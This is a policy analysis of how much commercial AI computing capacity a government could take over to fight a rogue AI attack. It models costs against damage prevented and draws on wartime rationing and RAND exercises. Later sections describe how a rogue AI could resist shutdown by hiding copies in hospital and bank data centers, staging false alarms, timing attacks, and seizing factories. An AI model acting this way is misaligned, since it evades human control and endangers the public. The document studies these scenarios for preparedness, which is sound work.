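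A scheme for accelerators could use the same three stages. The first might take capacity from AI developers' research, the second from long jobs that can wait, and the third from services people are using, starting with those whose loss would do the least harm. Developers would keep running their own machines, as the airlines do. Besides earning airlines money, the peacetime business keeps them familiar with the military's procedures, because they carry troops every month. AI providers would need regular drills to gain the same familiarity.

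The comparison is weak because the Pentagon used 4% of the roughly 450 aircraft enrolled in 2021, and other flights could carry most of the displaced passengers. A defense against rogue AI might need a far larger share of the accelerators. An airline also knows exactly who is booked on an aircraft, while a data center operator may not know which services depend on its accelerators.

A government could instead pay for the right to interrupt customers' work. Cloud companies already sell computing on these terms. Amazon's "spot" servers cost up to 90% less than the normal price, and Amazon can take them back with two minutes' warning. Customers who accept those terms have indicated that their work can stop, so officials don't have to work that out. But providers usually take spot servers back when someone else will pay full price, so there may be few left in a shortage.

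Interruptible contracts have failed when customers took the discount without expecting to be interrupted. For years, large electricity users in California paid lower rates in exchange for accepting power cuts that rarely came. When the cuts came repeatedly in the winter of 2000–01, many companies wanted to leave the program, and some kept their machines running and risked the penalties. The state suspended the penalties in January 2001. A contract for accelerators should therefore include real interruptions, perhaps an hour every few months, so that customers who can't cope find out early and drop out.

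The most expensive arrangement is for the government to own the accelerators. OpenAI asked for something close to this on May 26, 2026, when Lehane wrote to the four party leaders in Congress about a "strategic compute shortage". Lehane used "strategic compute" to mean a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff, which should be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". Lehane mainly argued that the government has to secure capacity before it is needed, because models improve within months but new capacity takes much longer to build.

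Lehane's example was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely soon after it became available. In the letter, he asked Congress and the administration to work out together how to end the shortage. The letter didn't specify a sum, a number of chips or a legal power, and it didn't discuss taking capacity from commercial users. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the matter, but the point that already having the machine saved time still holds.

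The letter also cites a news report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI, and argues that a one-time sum won't be enough. At a guessed $40,000 per installed H100-equivalent, $9 billion would buy 225,000. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 40 million that may now exist, and less than a tenth of the number five developers were using for research at the end of 2025.

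Interruptible contracts would be cheaper than buying accelerators. If accelerators rent for $3 an hour and customers accept possible interruption for a 10% discount, the right to interrupt 225,000 of them would cost about $590 million a year. Buying that many accelerators would cost $1.8 billion a year if they lasted five years, plus electricity and staff. But buying has a large advantage, because nobody loses a service when the government uses its own machines.

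Chips also lose value much faster than oil in a reserve does. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a reserve that equals 1% of it today will equal less than 0.4% in a year, which is probably why Lehane asked for capacity that is "refreshable". A modest reserve could still be worth having for the first day of an attack, because defenders could start using it at once while providers gave notice, saved their customers' data and tested what would break.

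## How much a government could take before the harm stops it

A government's own reserve might last through the first day of an attack. After that, officials would have to decide how much commercial capacity to take. If they start with the capacity whose loss would do the least harm, taking each further block does more harm than taking the one before and probably adds less to the defense. They should stop when taking the next block would do more harm than it prevents. Nobody has measured the harm done or the harm prevented, so the model below relies on assumptions and is most useful for showing which of them matter.

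### A model with ten blocks

Suppose the United States has 30 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of the world's stock, and can't use any chips abroad. Officials divide the domestic chips into ten blocks of 3 million and take the least harmful block first.

They begin with AI developers' research, which uses about a quarter of American capacity, according to the earlier estimate for the five largest developers. The real share may be higher. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan also estimates that paying customers accounted for at most 27–38%, so 62% is a more cautious minimum for the rest, which includes some service to free users. If the share were 62–73% at all five developers, 32–37% of American capacity would be going to something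 other than paying customers. The model uses 30%.

The market price of computing gives a rough idea of what the research is worth. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt data center full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month. That is about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, if the building holds 50,000 chips and each counts as 2.5. Developers wouldn't keep paying for capacity that was worth less to them than its price, so the model uses a loss of $3 an hour. It also uses $3 for advertising systems, in line with the earlier estimate. The higher figures in the table are guesses.

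The model compares the harm from taking capacity with the damage from an attack that would do $40 billion of damage a day, a little under half of US daily output. It assumes that each block of capacity lets defenders prevent half of the remaining damage.

| Share taken | What the latest 10% runs | Harm per H100-equivalent-hour | Harm per day | Damage prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Developers' research | $3 | $0.2 billion | $20 billion |
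| 20% | Developers' research | $3 | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% | Developers' research | $3 | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
| 40% | Advertising and social media feeds | $3 | $0.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | Jobs that can wait or run on smaller models | $6 | $0.4 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 60% | Everyday chatbots and coding tools | $15 | $1.1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 70% | Business services with weak fallbacks | $40 | $2.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
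| 80% | Services that companies can barely work without | $100 | $7.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The table leaves out the last 20% of capacity. Critical services use 3% in the model, roughly double what the earlier estimate for a hundred services the size of hospital note-writing suggests. The other 17% is at sites too small or too poorly secured for defense work. The model doesn't count deaths from the attack or from eviction.

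Officials should stop at 50% of AI computing capacity. Taking capacity from jobs that can wait does $0.4 billion of harm a day and prevents $1.25 billion of damage, but taking it from everyday chatbots and coding tools would do more harm than it prevented. This limit is well below the 71% implied by *AI 2027*, which counted the capacity that would be easy to bring together, whether or not taking it was worth the harm.

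Research capacity alone prevents $35 billion of damage a day, about 90% of what defenders achieve with the full 50%. A government too timid to take anything from customers would therefore lose fairly little, if the model is right about how quickly the benefit of extra capacity falls.

That assumption is the weakest. If each block prevented only a fifth of the remaining damage, more would be left for later blocks to prevent, and officials should go on to 60%. If defenders had software and staff for only 3 million H100-equivalents, officials should stop at 10%. Nobody has shown that a defense could make good use of the 15 million that 50% would provide.

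Cutting research may also do less harm than the table suggests if officials spread the cuts across developers. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing capacity used for it, so a developer that loses half of its research capacity slows down by 29%. Two weeks at that pace would set the developer back about four days. An official who needs only 15% of American capacity would then do less harm by halving every developer's research capacity than by stopping research at some of them.

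### Three cases

The table describes a severe attack lasting about two weeks. If the attack lasted six months, delaying jobs would do more harm per day. Even if that harm doubled, officials should still stop at 50%, because the attack does so much damage. They would need to stop at 40% only if the harm tripled.

A long crisis also gives companies time to install new chips. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the United States would have about 60% more after six months, and the government could return some of what it took. That growth depends on factories and construction sites continuing to operate during the attack.

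In a long, uncertain threat, the attackers may be dormant or already beaten, and nobody can tell. Suppose the expected damage averages $2 billion a day for six months. The first block then prevents $1 billion a day, the second $0.5 billion and the third $0.25 billion. With harm doubled to just over $0.4 billion a day for each block, officials should stop at 20%, because the third block would do more harm than it prevents. If the same threat lasted two weeks, they could justify 30%. Duration therefore matters more when the threat is weaker, because the harm and the benefit are closer in size.

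The hardest case is a disputed warning, where some experts say the $40 billion attack is about to begin and others call it a false alarm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that officials should adopt a containment measure when an incident would do about as much damage as the measure itself. When the warning is disputed, they must also consider how likely the attack is. In the model, the three research blocks are worth taking once the chance of a real attack passes 1%, 2% and 4% respectively. The threshold is 9% for advertising and 35% for jobs that can wait. Everyday chatbots are not worth taking even if the attack is certain.

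An official who puts the chance at 5% should therefore take 30% of capacity, which means stopping the developers' research without taking any capacity from customers. One who puts it at 20% would take 40%, and one who puts it just under 1% would take nothing. But by the first official's own estimate, there is a 95% chance that stopping the research, at a cost of about $9 billion over two weeks, will prove unnecessary.

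*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI that has escaped control should trigger an emergency response. Governments could agree in advance on how likely the danger must be before they act, but officials might still argue for days about whether the chance was 3% or 30%. Starting with a short research pause would limit the harm from that argument, because the government could end the pause as soon as the warning proved false.

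### A small mistake in the inventory

Suppose 1% of a research block, or 30,000 H100-equivalents, runs an unlisted critical service. If losing that service does $500 of harm per accelerator-hour, as with the fraud screening in the earlier example, taking that 1% does $360 million of harm a day and nearly triples the harm from taking the block.

In the severe attack, the computing capacity used for research would still be worth taking. Officials would have to stop at 40% only if slightly more than 2% of the capacity they had listed as running jobs that can wait was really running critical services. In the long, uncertain threat, misclassifying 1% of every block in this way would reduce the justified share from 20% to 10%.

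These figures assume that nobody corrects the mistake. If the service's operator could get its capacity back within a day, the mistake would cost $360 million instead of about $5 billion over two weeks. A fast appeal would therefore avoid almost as much of the cost as a perfect inventory, but it would not prevent deaths on the first day.

### What the public would accept

Politics may limit a government to taking a smaller share of computing capacity than would be justified. People can see when a family's benefits are late, but they can't identify a family that kept its water because defenders stopped an attack. Fear could have the opposite effect, because frightened people may accept sacrifices that do little to protect them.

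The next table shows both effects. The third column shows the results if the public gives the government credit for only a fifth of the damage it prevents, and the fourth shows the results if fear makes the attack seem five times as damaging as it is.

| Case | Justified share | If the public undervalues defense | If the public is frightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, severe attack | 50% | 40% | 60% |
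| Long, uncertain threat | 20% | None | 40% |
| Disputed warning, with a 5% chance | 30% | None | 40% |

In a severe attack, when the damage is obvious, public opinion only slightly changes how much capacity a government could take. It matters far more in the other two cases, where the government may be unable to take even research capacity or may take much more than it should.

### Cars and gasoline in the Second World War

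The US halt to car production in 1942 is a good comparison for stopping AI research because it took away future products but left existing ones in use. The government froze car sales on January 1, less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It planned to ban production from January 15 but delayed the ban to February 2 after more than 400 car dealers met with a House committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). By late February every manufacturer had stopped, and none made another civilian car until October 1945.

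*The Auto Industry Goes to War* describes a stockpile of 520,000 new cars that the government set aside for "essential drivers". By April 1944 only 30,000 were left. According to the National WWII Museum's *Making Automobiles Last During World War II*, the buyers were doctors, police officers, firefighters, farmers and a few war workers, and they had to own a car with more than 40,000 miles on it. Many people complained that the wartime restrictions on drivers were un-American. The share of households with a car fell from 88% in 1941 to about 73% in 1945.

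The dealers won a delay of less than three weeks, so a government can evidently stop a large industry's civilian production quickly when an attack has just happened. The manufacturers received huge military contracts, so they had less reason to resist than AI developers might. A developer that lost its research capacity to defense would be in a similar position only if the government paid it to do the defensive work.

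Rationing gasoline took much longer, because it affected people's daily lives. The country had plenty of gasoline but was running out of rubber for tires, so the government needed people to drive less. President Roosevelt's aides urged him to ration gasoline, but midterm elections were coming, and he called for a scrap-rubber drive instead. Nationwide rationing began on December 1, 1942, almost a year after Pearl Harbor and a few weeks after the elections.

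Once gasoline rationing began, most people complied. American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas* reports that consumption fell by 40% in 1943 and 1944, and that the black market took about 5% of the civilian supply at its peak. Everyone received a basic ration, and about half of car owners persuaded a local board that they needed more. A windshield sticker showed each driver's category, so neighbors could see who had claimed an exemption. Under an earlier scheme in the eastern states, 200 members of Congress caused an outcry by obtaining cards for unlimited gasoline.

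Officials could make AI exemptions visible in the same way, but a public list of protected services would also show the attackers which data centers the government was most reluctant to touch. A safer choice might be to publish only the rules and the number of exemptions, and let a court or a congressional committee inspect the names.

People were much less patient with a ban on pleasure driving. The government imposed it in 17 eastern states in January 1943 "without any warning", according to TIME's *After Such Pleasures*. Inspectors had to decide whether a driver was going to work or to a concert. The government lifted the ban on March 22 but later brought it back in twelve states, TIME reported, and dropped it for good in September. Chester Bowles, who was running rationing in Connecticut, called the ban a "fiasco", and it probably saved very little gasoline, according to American Heritage.

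An order barring people from using chatbots for entertainment would have the same problem, because providers would have to judge the purpose of every request. A limit on each account's use would be easier to enforce and would probably cause less resentment.

### A rationing plan without a war

Congress was much less willing to approve rationing in peacetime. A 1975 law required the president to prepare a standby plan for rationing gasoline in a severe shortage. In *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress*, Carter (1979) conceded that no plan could seem fair to everyone but warned that having none would leave the country vulnerable. The Senate approved the plan on May 9, 1979, but the House rejected it the next day by 246 votes to 159 (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 128*).

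A second attempt failed in July, when the House voted 232 to 187 to give Congress two chances to reject any plan, once when the president wrote it and again when the president tried to use it (The Michigan Daily, *Rationing bill collapses in House*). Carter signed a rationing law in November. The plan that followed applied only if the country lost 20% of its petroleum supplies for at least 30 days, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980). A motion that could have led the House to block that plan failed by four votes (Voteview, *96th Congress > House > Vote 1071*).

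A similar condition would make a plan for AI capacity useless in an attack that lasted less than 30 days. Carter's experience also suggests that legislators find it easier to reject a plan while its drawbacks are certain and the emergency is hypothetical. But the gasoline plan would have affected almost every driver in the country. A plan that began with the research capacity of five companies would have far fewer opponents, though they would be rich and well represented in Washington.

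### What RAND's participants recommended

Current and former officials have rehearsed a rogue AI attack, but nobody appears to have asked them how much computing capacity they would take. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises at RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a fictional cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had begun to take over factories.

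Participants in every exercise wanted to shut down infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure to protect it from the attack. They doubted that the government could do this, and they asked for ways to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. They also had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they had to start from the government's general list of critical sectors.

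They knew that emergency measures would hurt the public but couldn't estimate how much, so they asked for an analysis of the side effects. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and healthcare. But when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. A government facing a real attack might well do the same and take more capacity than a calm analysis would justify.

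Some steps seemed worth taking whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. In every exercise, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. Smith and colleagues don't report anyone proposing to take commercial computing capacity to run that defensive AI.

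The exercises are weak evidence about how far a real government would go. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials, and none had to answer to a hospital that had lost its software. The exercises also took place in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Still, the participants asked for much of what an eviction plan needs, especially a list of systems and an estimate of the harm from turning each one off.

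### Whether critical services lower the ceiling

If critical services use only a few percent of accelerators, they barely reduce how much a government could take. In the model, officials stop at 50% because of the harm to ordinary customers and the falling benefit of extra capacity, and they would stop there even if critical services used 10%. The government can therefore protect all critical services and still take as much as it can justify.

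That holds only if providers can separate critical requests from the rest. If they can't, how much capacity critical services share with others matters more than how much they use.

Eviction could benefit critical services, because the attack threatens them too. For the ten hospitals in the earlier example, the upper estimate for losing all computers for two weeks was about 70 deaths, and the estimate for losing the AI tools was 25. On those figures, eviction would save lives overall if it reduced the chance of losing all the computers by more than 36 percentage points. Few evictions would reduce any single hospital's risk that much. But even a small reduction would be enough if the hospitals kept the heart-trace software, whose loss accounts for all 25 deaths.

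The case for a lower ceiling is stronger over a longer period. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms that use AI said they were using agents at least moderately. Agents carry out tasks themselves, so a company that loses them has to find people to do the work, not just check it. Jackson also expects accidents to become more common as companies add AI to complicated systems in which one failure quickly causes another. A sudden eviction would strain those systems in the same way.

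Growth in total capacity should offset some of this. It would be more worrying if developers came to use most of their chips to serve customers, because officials would then reach the most harmful cuts much sooner.

### How an attacker could exploit reluctance

An attacker that understood this would try to make eviction as harmful as possible. It could strike in the week before a tax deadline, or in winter when hospitals are full. It could disable telephone lines first, so that companies had no fallback for their chatbots. If good timing tripled the harm from every block that serves customers, officials in the severe case would have to stop at 40%.

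Stopping research costs about the same in every week of the year, so an attacker could do little to raise that cost through timing. To prevent the government from using research capacity, the attacker would have to disable the research data centers. If it disabled both the research and the advertising capacity, the government could justify taking only 30% of the original total, all of it from customers, and the harm would be $4.4 billion a day, more than three times as much as before. Officials should therefore protect the large research data centers as carefully as they would a reserve of their own.

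A rogue AI could also run copies of itself in data centers that hospitals and banks use, so that officials would hesitate to shut those data centers down. Or it could stage false alarms to provoke unnecessary evictions. A few of these would do real damage and make the public less willing to accept the next eviction.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can deter such an attacker. If a society can survive the loss of its data centers or networks, its leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown, and an AI planning to seize power has to take that threat seriously. There is no evidence yet that any AI system would reason this way. But preparation would also reduce the harm from an attack, so it is worth doing even if the deterrence argument is wrong.

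### The cheapest ways to raise the ceiling

The best value probably comes from finding the critical services and giving them separate accounts with their AI providers. If 10,000 organizations each spent $5,000 on this, the total would be $50 million. In the severe case, it could prevent the kind of mistake that would force officials to stop at 40%, keeping another 3 million H100-equivalents available. That is about $17 per H100-equivalent.

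By the earlier estimates, advance contracts that let the government interrupt customers would cost about $2,600 a year for each H100-equivalent, and government-owned chips would cost about $8,000. Officials could use the capacity from either at once and without a legal dispute, which an inventory wouldn't allow. But a government with little money should start with the inventory.

The next step is to test fallbacks. A hospital or benefits office can turn off its AI tools for an afternoon to see what happens, though this may require some overtime and inconvenience a few people. These tests help most in a long crisis, when failing fallbacks could force the government to give capacity back.

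Drafting the legal orders would cost even less, and it may have to come before everything else. In the model, the first 40% of capacity taken comes from research and advertising, but an ordinary rated order may not reach the chips companies keep for their own use. Without a directive ready to sign, officials could find it easiest to take the capacity that customers need.

All these preparations depend on one another, so comparing them by cost can mislead. For example, a perfect list of hospital accounts would be of little use to a government that needed three weeks to decide who could sign the order. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) assessed 13 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis. In some scenarios where AI escapes control, it rated 12 of the 13 as indispensable, meaning that failing at any one of them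 could ruin the response. The researchers made the ratings themselves and call the results illustrative, but they also judged that governments could do few of these things in time without preparing.
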